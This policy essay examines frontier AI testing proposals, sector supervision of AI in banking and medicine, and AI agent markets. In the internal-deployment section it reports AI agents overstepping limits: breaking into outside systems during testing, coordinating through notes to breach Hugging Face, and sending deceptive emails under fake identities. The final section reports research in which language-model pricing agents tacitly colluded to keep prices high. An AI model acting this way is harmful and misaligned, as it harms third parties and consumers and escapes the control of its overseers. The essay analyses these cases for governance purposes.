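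A full evaluation has to cover the safeguards as well as the model. A model that could help someone attack a power grid may be safe to sell if it reliably refuses such requests and the developer watches for misuse, but it is dangerous if a thief copies its trained parameters and removes the safeguards. For this reason, OpenAI and Anthropic want the law to require security for the parameters as well as testing.

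Evaluators do not have good tests for everything on the list. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology examines OpenAI's proposal for a federal law clause by clause. Khan points out that loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors, are two of the proposal's main risks but have no accepted measurement. The proposal also relies throughout on the term "severe risk" without defining it. Definitions can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not decided which incidents companies must report.

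It is also unclear who should do the testing. Anthropic proposes that developers test their own models and also bring in an independent evaluator to read the unredacted risk report, question the developer and publish a review. OpenAI proposes that private auditors check compliance every year. Khan objects that hardly any qualified auditors exist, and that the government could do the work itself, perhaps sooner and more independently, because there are only about five frontier developers. Khan seems right given the current number of companies, but the government's work would get harder if each company started releasing models much more often.

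### Two companies' answers to who decides

OpenAI published its proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day that Trump signed the order. Developers would have to submit the most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models. This duty would begin once CAISI had the staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its legal deadline for any reason, such as a shortage of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

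Amodei prefers to regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft in the United States. Models would go through technical tests and audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that failed. Amodei argues that transparency was the right policy in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take and a detailed law might have targeted the wrong ones. He thinks the law should now set binding requirements because the risks have arrived.

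Anthropic's framework is more cautious than its chief executive's essay. It offers blocking powers as a menu of options, and says that governments could begin with something lighter. In one version, an agency would look for four kinds of violation:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
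- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent overreach, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for each remedy, or forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk.

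An aviation authority examines the aircraft itself and withholds a certificate until it is satisfied. Under the limited-discretion version of Anthropic's design, the agency would depend on someone else to find the danger. Much of the review could also take place after release, because evaluators would regularly examine the developer's latest risk report rather than clear each model in advance. Anthropic's design is therefore closer to OpenAI's than the comparison with aviation suggests. The two still differ widely on missing evaluations, which are violations in Anthropic's design but can be a reason to go ahead in OpenAI's.

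| Rule or proposal | Who tests | Who decides on release | What happens if the model does badly | What happens if the test is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Federal officials, if the developer agrees | Developer | The developer may still release it | Access ends after 30 days at most |
| OpenAI's design | CAISI | Developer | The developer publishes the findings and its response | The developer may release it |
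| Anthropic's design | Developer and independent evaluator | Developer, subject to an agency or court | Fines, bans or restrictions | The agency may seek the same remedies |
| Senate draft | In dispute | Developer, subject to a government block | The government may block it, and the developer may go to court | Unsettled |

OpenAI's design has advantages. No official could keep a model off the market for political reasons or by failing to respond. A fixed deadline lets companies plan. Publishing a bad evaluation would hurt the developer, particularly with customers who have to justify what they buy. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised evaluation, so a developer that released an unevaluated model would lose a large customer. Developers would remain liable for severe harm.

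The deadline is much harder to defend. Khan observes that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. Suppose CAISI can run one evaluation at a time and each takes 30 days, so it finishes about 12 a year. If five developers each submit three models a year, they can release three of the 15 without a finished evaluation. If AI then speeds up research so much that they submit 30 in total, they can release 18 without one. The share released without a finished evaluation rises from a fifth to three fifths, even though the law hasn't changed. A deadline also rewards developers for handing over documents slowly, unless the clock stops while CAISI waits for them. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. That would keep most of the predictability and remove the worst failure.

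Liability and disclosure may be enough for ordinary harm, but they do little about a catastrophe that no company could pay for. Khan makes a similar point about events that liability cannot undo.

### Delay, capture and the advantage of incumbents

Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he thought the earlier draft might make the United States lose its lead over China. Delaying a model's release also has a domestic downside, because nobody can benefit from the model in the meantime.

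How much delay is acceptable depends mostly on how likely one thinks a disaster is. Suppose that a month's delay costs society $1 billion in lost benefits, and that one model in 1,000 would cause $10 trillion of damage if released without testing. The expected damage is then $10 billion per model, and a month of testing is worthwhile if it prevents more than a tenth of that damage. If only one model in 100,000 is that dangerous, the expected damage is $100 million, and even perfect testing would not justify the delay. No one has a reliable figure for this probability, so people who agree on how a testing requirement would work can still disagree about whether to impose one.

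Companies could capture their regulator, so that it comes to serve them, by influencing how it measures risk, which would be less visible than influencing its final decision. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements of recursive self-improvement together with the developers, using data they supply. Khan argues that whoever shapes the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, and that this influence would outlast the wording of any statute. CAISI can hardly do without the companies' expertise, but it could still publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

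A developer might shop around for the most lenient evaluator. To address this, Anthropic proposes that agencies rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign highly rated ones at random. It also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, so that none depends on the company whose model it is reviewing. Random assignment looks more important, because an evaluator that can lose a client has a reason to be lenient even if a fund pays it.

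The complaint that the August framework favors incumbents is persuasive because the framework is secret. Only a handful of companies attended when officials presented it, according to Nolan's source. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview and that a coalition of left and right groups wants the text published. A company that knows the criteria can plan its next model and launch dates around them, while a rival has to guess. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, also objected to it. Publishing everything except the benchmark questions would address most of this complaint without making the review easier to pass.

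Any mandatory check before release would still give incumbents some advantage. Khan compares the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Under Anthropic's financial thresholds, a company would not face these requirements until it had $500 million in revenue to help pay for them.

The two companies also disagree about when federal law should override state AI laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place, and the Senate draft would override state AI laws too. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal law were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework. Khan worries that there might be no working rule for years, because Congress can override SB 53 in a day but building evaluation methods and training assessors will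 take much longer.

### Claude Mythos Preview and release to a few

A developer that doubts whether a model is safe for everyone can release it to a limited group of users. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which Anthropic released in restricted form in 2026. Amodei describes it as proof that AI models now matter to national strategy and says it "scrambled" the cybersecurity landscape.

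Staged release makes sense for a model that can find security holes, because both attackers and defenders can use that ability. If a bank's security team gets the model first, it can find and repair holes before a criminal with a similar model finds them. This advantage lasts only until attackers get a comparable model. If one becomes freely available after six months and the bank needs nine to repair its systems, attackers will have three months to find the remaining holes. Each additional partner with early access also gives thieves another place to steal it from. Anthropic's framework therefore requires outsiders with privileged access to protect it in proportion to its sensitivity.

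Federal law did not require Anthropic to hold the model back. The company set its own threshold and decided for itself, so the restriction depended on its judgement and its willingness to forgo sales. A competitor in the same position could have put the model on general sale. Restricting access also means deciding whose systems get protection first, which is an odd decision to leave to a supplier. A rural hospital needs early access as much as a large bank does, but has much less influence over who gets it.

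The release of Mythos changed the politics of testing. In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group to oversee testing before deployment. In *White House working group on AI*, a statement for the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, Hardin (2026) called Mythos a "wakeup call" and described the plan as a possible change of course. A month later, Trump's order adopted something close to staged release as policy. Developers and the government would choose trusted partners together, and officials would try to get suitable models to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Amodei cited Mythos as evidence that disclosure was no longer enough. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thought the order too weak and told reporters that the government needed the power to block releases, according to CGTN (2026).

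### Later versions and withdrawal

Developers update their models often, so an approval process needs a rule for when a new version must go through it again. OpenAI asks for clear thresholds and wants to protect "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing improvements in small steps. Anthropic would require new documentation when a model is materially more capable than any the developer has released before, or when a model of similar ability has materially weaker safeguards. The second condition is good because a developer can make a product more dangerous by loosening its filters, without changing the model.

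However, small updates can add up. Suppose a version needs a new evaluation only if it scores at least five points higher than the one before. Ten updates of four points each would raise the score by 40 points without triggering an evaluation. Measuring from the last version evaluators tested would prevent this, because the second update would trigger a new evaluation. Anthropic also wants a risk report at least every six months, and more often if progress speeds up, which would catch some of the gradual change however small each update was.

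The public version of such a report is supposed to let a reader reach roughly the same conclusion about the risk as someone with all the developer's information. METR's review suggests that Anthropic's reporting has not always met that standard.

Withdrawing a model is technically simple when it runs on its developer's servers. The developer can cut off one customer, disable one function or shut down the whole service within hours. In practice, withdrawal may be much harder. If thousands of hospitals and tax offices have built their work around a model, switching it off would itself cause harm, and a regulator will hesitate longer as more customers join. An agency that wants to keep the option open would have to ask deployers to arrange a fallback from the start, such as an older model or staff who can still do the work by hand.

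### Models that never reach the gate

No one can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so testing and approval would have to be finished before release. The August framework apparently leaves such models out. Nolan notes that this would exempt the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are not far behind the leading American models. A voluntary American review probably would not have covered these releases anyway.

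American open-weight developers see both a benefit and a risk in the exemption. They avoid the review, but customers may come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Khan points out that incident reporting also has a gap for open-weight models, because a developer cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines. The review can still slow the spread of a dangerous ability by holding back closed models, which tend to have it first. After that, protection depends on defences such as better-secured software.

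The other large gap is internal deployment, where real incidents occurred in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had reached outside systems during testing. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company's service and made changes there. The contractor Irregular had misconfigured the test environment, and said the model had not escaped from a properly closed one. Irregular described Anthropic's earlier cases as the same type of mistake.

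In a more troubling case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach involved an unreleased model. OpenAI researchers later traced the incident to early May, when agents struggling with assigned security tasks began to leave notes for one another and share the work. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

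In July the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They included deceptive emails and fake online identities. The institute counts these as a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. They show that testing a model can cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, but they are weak evidence of how often the public versions would act this way, because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards.

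Requiring approval before public release would have stopped none of this. The duty to report incidents might not have covered it either. OpenAI's proposal covers critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", which would seem to exclude a model that is still in testing. Anthropic's definition includes loss of control that kills or injures somebody, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that quietly broke into a company's servers and hurt nobody might meet neither condition.

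For internal use, OpenAI wants certified assessors to periodically examine highly capable deployments, and Anthropic would include internal models in its risk reports when they are substantially riskier than those on sale. Under the August framework, developers would apparently have to keep a submitted model in a high-security environment during the review, log access in detail, and limit their own employees' use of it. That would come close to blocking internal deployment, but only during the review and only for developers that volunteer.

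Requiring developers to get permission before using a new model internally would close the gap, but developers run unfinished models constantly. An agency that had to approve every experiment would either stop research or approve nearly everything with little scrutiny. Binding standards for test environments, with a duty to report promptly whenever an agent escapes one, would require far less work from the regulator. They would also have been relevant to every incident the three companies disclosed.

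European officials may be the first to test how far existing law reaches. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue the AI Act exempts research, including this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could restrict the sale of a finished model but could not use the Act to regulate the tests in which earlier versions broke into other people's computers.

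## Supervision in finance, medicine and other regulated sectors

After release, the same general model can score loan applications at a bank, summarise scans in a hospital, plan maintenance on a power grid and draft briefs at a law firm. Banks already answer to banking supervisors, hospitals to health authorities, grid operators to energy regulators, and lawyers to judges and bar associations. The model's developer usually answers to none of them, because it doesn't lend money, treat patients, run a grid or practise law.

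Sector regulators act on the firms they can reach. When two New York lawyers submitted a brief in 2023 that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The lawyers should have checked the citations, and the fine gave others a reason to do so. But it did not change the model, and lawyers elsewhere kept citing invented cases in their filings.

### Sector regulators and horizontal law

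A banking supervisor can recognize a reckless loan book, has examiners who know the largest banks well, and can shut a bank down. But it sees only how banks use a model. Suppose a model used by both banks and hospitals sometimes drops the minus sign when it reads scanned tables. Bank examiners might notice some odd credit decisions, and hospital inspectors might notice some odd laboratory summaries, but neither would have much reason to contact the other.

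A horizontal law applies to a technology wherever people use it. Its regulator could have the developer fix the minus signs once for everybody, though it would know less about the harm a wrong sign does in a laboratory report. The two approaches can also conflict. Clancy (2024), in *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks*, reported a policy-maker's concern that the European Commission's new role could clash with the European Central Bank's supervision of banks' models. The Act reduces that risk by generally leaving financial supervisors to enforce its rules on high-risk systems that banks use in financial services.

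The AI Act places its heaviest use-specific duties on high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or help keep an electricity supply safe. Each company in the supply chain has different duties. The developer of a general model must give documentation to companies that build on it. A software company that turns the model into a credit-scoring product must manage the product's risks, test it and document it. The bank that buys the product must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and report serious incidents.

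A firm can take on the heavier duties almost by accident. If a bank starts scoring applicants with a general office assistant not sold for that purpose, the Act treats the bank as the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for a design it knows very little about. This gives banks a good reason to buy products meant for the job, but it doesn't give them access to information the developer withholds.

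None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The amending law that delayed them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley, six days before many of them were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, which is a delay of 16 months.
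- August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws regulate, which is a delay of a year.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the same amendments expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. For now, the AI Act gives the EU stronger powers over the developers of general models than over a bank that uses one to refuse loans, though the bank must still obey data protection, consumer and banking law.

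### Model-risk rules for banks

Banking supervisors were dealing with unreliable models long before chatbots. They use the term "model risk" for the danger that a bank will lose money by relying on a bad calculation or misusing a good one. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced the guidance that had set the standard since 2011. The new document, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A typical example is a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of defaulting.

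A bank first judges how important each model is, based on what it uses the model for and how much business depends on it. It then validates the most important models most closely. Reviewers check whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, and monitor it for signs that it no longer fits. They need enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it, and enough standing in the bank to get it fixed. The guidance calls this kind of review "effective challenge".

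A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to choose controls for these systems through their ordinary risk management. An agent that reads a loan application, asks for missing documents and drafts the decision therefore has no guidance of its own, although the formula that estimates defaults is covered in detail. The guidance is also meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. In April, the OCC, which supervises national banks, promised in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on banks' use of AI. The request was still only planned on July 9, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in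 the Era of AI* (2026).

The exclusion leaves a large gap that deleting the footnote would not fill. Under the guidance, a bank should understand a supplier's model, including its design and development data, even though the supplier may keep the code, data and method secret. Hardly anyone outside the developer has that information about a frontier model.

Comparing predictions with outcomes also takes time. Suppose a bank needs two years to see which car loans go bad, and the developer replaces its model every four months. By the time the first results arrive, the developer will have replaced the model six times. The bank can speed this up by running old applications through each new version and comparing its predictions with the known outcomes. But the bank knows the outcomes only for loans it granted, so the test provides little evidence about the applicants it turned away.

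The international guidance does cover AI agents. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, proposed 12 practices in June. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to a system's autonomy and risk, and asks firms to consider how many of them rely on the same few suppliers. The FSB offers the practices as options and says they are not an international standard. It found that banks were still more cautious about using AI in core financial decisions than in back-office work, which gives supervisors some time to write firmer rules.

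### Twenty banks and one model

Examining banks one at a time misses the risks they share. Suppose the lending system at each of 20 banks has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 fail in the same month is 0.01^20, or 10^-40, which is effectively zero. If all 20 depend on one model and fail only when it does, the chance is 1%, and they would all fail together about once every eight years.

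| Cause of failure | Chance that at least one bank fails | Chance that all 20 fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes at each bank | 18% | 10^-40 |
| One model for all 20 | 1% | 1% |
| Two independent models, ten banks each | 2% | 0.01% |
| One model (0.2%) plus separate causes (0.8%) | 15% | 0.2% |

In every row, the average is 0.2 failures a month, and an examiner who visited any one bank would find a risk of about 1%. Sharing a model makes a month with any failures much less likely, but if all 20 banks fail together, their customers may not be able to borrow elsewhere, as they could if only one failed. In the last row, which is probably the most realistic, only a fifth of each bank's risk comes from the shared model, but that is enough to make a joint failure likely within a few decades.

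Backups help only if they are separate. If each bank has a main model and a backup that each fail 1% of the time, independently of each other, the chance that both fail at once is 0.01%. But if both models run on a cloud service with a 0.2% chance of failing, that chance can't fall below 0.2%.

An error in a shared model is harder to deal with than an outage, because it can go unnoticed. If 20 banks use a model that underestimates the risk of lending to one type of borrower, all of them could build up bad loans for years and discover the problem in the same recession. The European Central Bank found that AI could expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

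Failures at suppliers are already common. Third parties caused a third of the technology failures covered in the EU's first annual report on such failures (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with a supplier, and malicious acts made up a fairly small share of the major ones (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*). These figures cover technology suppliers of every kind, so they don't measure how often AI models fail.

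### Supervising the suppliers

The EU and the UK now directly supervise some technology suppliers to financial firms. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. European authorities use these registers to identify the suppliers the financial system depends on (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). In November 2025, they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

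OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials said AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable. Their interest makes commercial sense, since a bank may find it easier to justify buying from a supplier that its own regulators inspect.

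Under DORA, a designated supplier gets a lead overseer, which can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. The overseer can fine a supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it delays opening its records. DORA has no similar fine for rejecting a recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. That threat is much weaker against the supplier of a model most banks can't do without than against a small supplier.

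Regulators also have less control over decisions made abroad. Some of the designated companies are EU subsidiaries of American groups, and Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. With AI, staff in California would usually make the most important decisions, such as how to train a model and when to retire it.

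In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers count as critical, based on whether disruption to their services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be on the list of critical suppliers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The Treasury named four cloud and technology providers in July: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Supervision began on July 13, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

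Banks often reach AI models through these cloud companies, so British supervisors may learn something about the models anyway. But a cloud service can run without faults while the model on it gives bad answers. Both regimes also leave banks responsible for managing their suppliers. A small bank is unlikely to persuade a frontier developer to change its contract, which is the best argument for having a public authority do it.

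### AI agents and Mythos-class attacks

For years, the Bank of England maintained that its existing rules were enough for AI. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described a June 30 speech by Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, as a potential shift. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that keeping a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic.

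If a bank's agents take 50,000 actions a day and a person needs a minute to review each one, the bank would need more than 100 full-time reviewers, most of whom would soon be approving actions without reading them. The bank could instead cap what an agent may spend, review only unusual actions and make a named executive answerable for the results. Breeden said that better accountability frameworks might be needed but did not propose one. By October, American and European supervisors were questioning banks about their agents, their use of Chinese-built models and their plans for recovering from cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*).

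Cyberattacks are Breeden's most immediate concern. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said the company may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", as Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April. In May, British authorities said frontier models could already hack better, faster and more cheaply than a skilled practitioner, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026).

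Bailey (2026) was more measured when he wrote to the Treasury Committee in July. He noted that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind, but that success in simulations did not prove that such models could reliably attack well-defended targets. The models were also expensive to run at scale, and only trusted partners could use the most powerful versions. He did not expect these limits to last. Breeden estimated that open models lagged the best closed ones by only four to eight months. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had breached Hugging Face also gives some reason to doubt that the models' success is limited to simulations.

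Bailey thinks that repairs could become a systemic risk even without an attacker. By May 22, Anthropic said it had used Mythos to identify 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. Each real vulnerability needs a patch, which every bank that uses the software has to test and install. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. A bank that installs a patch within a day may break its own systems, but testing it for a month is also dangerous because, as Breeden pointed out, attackers can study a published patch to find the vulnerability it fixes.

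Faster patches and better models do not completely solve this, so the Bank is considering how firms would recover. One option is to require important firms to be able to rebuild their core systems from scratch in an isolated environment. Another is a stand-in facility that would provide a minimum service while a bank was down. Breeden cited Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme as an example of arrangements that let one institution take over another's basic functions. These measures are expensive, but they would also protect against causes of failure that nobody has thought of.

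International bodies share similar views of the danger. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) write for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* that AI is making the discovery and potential exploitation of vulnerabilities faster, more frequent and broader. Bailey, who also chairs the FSB, told G20 finance ministers in August that frontier AI could undermine confidence across the whole market, especially because firms rely on "highly concentrated" suppliers (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*).

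### Medical devices that change after approval

Medical regulators have a more developed way of handling models that change. In the United States, software that diagnoses or treats disease can count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer that improves its AI through retraining could therefore have to submit a new application for almost every improvement.

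In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve certain changes to medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. According to FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. It still needs one for a significant change outside the plan, and it can't use the plan to give the device a new purpose.

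The plan for a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner, provided that the new version finds at least 90% of the strokes in a test set of 200 stroke scans. Luck affects the result of a test that size. A version with a true detection rate of 88% would pass about 22% of the time. If the manufacturer tried three such versions in a year, each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one would pass is a little over half. Frequent updates therefore need larger tests or a limit on the number of attempts.

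The plan depends on the manufacturer knowing what it will change. If the stroke program runs on another company's general model, that company decides when to replace the model and what to change. The manufacturer may learn only that the new model is "better", so it can't describe the change in advance, and the new model may behave differently on every kind of scan. Epoch AI tested a Claude model in October, and Anthropic had replaced it by Epoch's next test in November.

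The manufacturer could submit each new model to the FDA. If collecting evidence and getting clearance takes eight months and the developer replaces its model every four, the device will always be two generations behind. That may be acceptable for finding strokes. An old model with a known error rate can be safer than a new one with an unknown rate, as long as the developer keeps the old one running. A contract can secure this for a few years. With an open-weight model, the manufacturer could keep running its own copy indefinitely, since nobody can withdraw it.

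A plan could also approve a test instead of a change, and allow any underlying model that passes it into the device. This could work for the stroke program, which gives one of two answers that doctors can later confirm. It would work badly for an assistant that answers any question a doctor asks, because no test set covers everything that might come up. The FDA could limit such an assistant to a list of tasks and require a test for each, but the assistant would then lose much of what makes a general model useful.

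All of this applies only to products with a medical purpose, which the FDA judges mainly by what the manufacturer intends the product to do. A general chatbot not marketed for diagnosis can fall outside the device rules even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. A doctor who pastes a scan into it gets an answer from a product that no device reviewer has checked. As general models improve, more medical work could shift from products the FDA examines to products it doesn't.

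### Incident reports and near misses

Testing before release doesn't find every problem, so regulators also rely on reports from the people who use a system. Under DORA, a financial firm must first report a major technology incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused. Device manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals may report malfunctions voluntarily.

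A hospital need not tell the FDA about an error that hurts nobody, such as when software overlooks a stroke but a doctor notices and treats the patient in time. This is a serious weakness where AI is concerned, because hospitals are usually the first to see these near misses, and manufacturers can't report errors they never hear about. A confident wrong answer is also harder to recognize as a malfunction than a broken pump is.

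Pooling reports makes rare faults visible. If a fault affects one scan in 10,000, a hospital that runs 2,000 scans a month will see it about once every five months and may well attribute it to chance. Fifty such hospitals would together see it about ten times a month. If the fault lies in a general-purpose model, banks and insurers may be seeing it too, but they report to different authorities on different forms. A common form that recorded the underlying model and its version would let those authorities match their cases without having to merge.

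People report near misses more readily when they won't be punished for it. In American aviation, pilots send confidential reports to NASA rather than to the regulator that could suspend their licences, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A similar system for AI would have to protect the hospital or bank that reports, and probably also the employee who overrode the software.

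### When a supplier's model is withdrawn

Once enough reports describe the same fault, a regulator or the developer may want to withdraw the model. Firms that depend on it would then need a replacement. The European Central Bank advises financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to prepare fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

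Switching to a backup model is harder than switching to a backup power supply. A bank will have written its instructions and set its approval limits around the first model, and the second may respond differently to the same instructions. The bank would have to validate the backup in advance and again after every update, which could nearly double the cost of validation.

The backup may also have too little capacity. Suppose one model serves 14 of the 20 banks and its rival serves the other six. If the rival can expand by 30% at short notice, it can take on 1.8 more banks, so at least 12 of the 14 would have to wait. Supervisors can calculate this before an emergency and decide which services should move first, presumably payments before marketing. They can also withdraw some faulty models in stages, for example by stopping new loan decisions at once while the model continues to answer routine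 questions. This would take too long if the fault let intruders into the bank.

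## Markets in which AI agents trade with one another

In a market where AI agents act for both buyers and sellers, a customer's agent would search for sellers, question their agents, bargain, accept an offer and pay, and the customer might see only the receipt. A bank can cap what its own agents spend and hold an executive responsible for them, but such controls are much less effective in this kind of market, because prices depend on how the agents respond to each other, which no single firm decides.

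### What agents could improve

Searching for a better deal takes time, so people usually stop early. Suppose that phoning ten suppliers takes 100 minutes and saves a buyer $40 on average. If the buyer's time is worth $30 an hour, the calls cost $50 and aren't worth making. If an agent can make the same enquiries for 50 cents, they become worthwhile. Economists call the costs of finding and making a deal "transaction costs", and Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect agents to reduce them substantially. Sellers also have less room to overcharge when buyers can compare more offers.

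Agents could also make deals that people would never bother to arrange. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two travellers whose agents want the same accommodation on the same date. One agent gives up the accommodation in return for a payment, which it can spend on a request that matters more to its traveller.

All of this assumes that an agent knows what its user wants. Hadfield and Koh explain that agents' mistakes do little harm to prices if the market is large and the mistakes are random and independent. But if many agents favour the same marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want. Agents that run on the same model could easily share such a bias.

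Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by the economist Annie Liang, in which an AI "clone" of a person searches an unlimited population for that person's best match. When a good match depends on many traits, small errors in the clone leave the person worse off than if they had met just two people themselves. Agents may therefore be much better at simple purchases, such as printer paper, than at choosing a business partner.

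### High prices without an agreement

Sellers' agents can keep prices high even if nobody tells them to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language-model agents set prices against each other over many rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation. The agents could not communicate, but they still quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level.

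Small changes in the instructions affected prices, which were higher when the text repeated the goal of long-run profit than when it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. To find out why, Fish and colleagues stopped some runs, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and restarted them. Prices rose substantially, so reasoning about avoiding price wars was at least part of the cause.

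*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, October 2026) tested markets with four sellers and models from four companies. Each product cost 1.00 to make. If each seller sets its most profitable price given the others' prices in a single round, all four charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each. A monopolist that owned all four sellers would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 from each.

When all four sellers charge 2.05, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 that round, 0.14 more than before. But if its rivals then drop to 1.33 for good and it has to follow, it earns 0.12 less in every later round than it did at 2.05, and after two such rounds it has lost more than it gained. A seller that expects this has a reason to keep its price high, even without an agreement.

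Lee ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 rounds. Markets with only Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT agents captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

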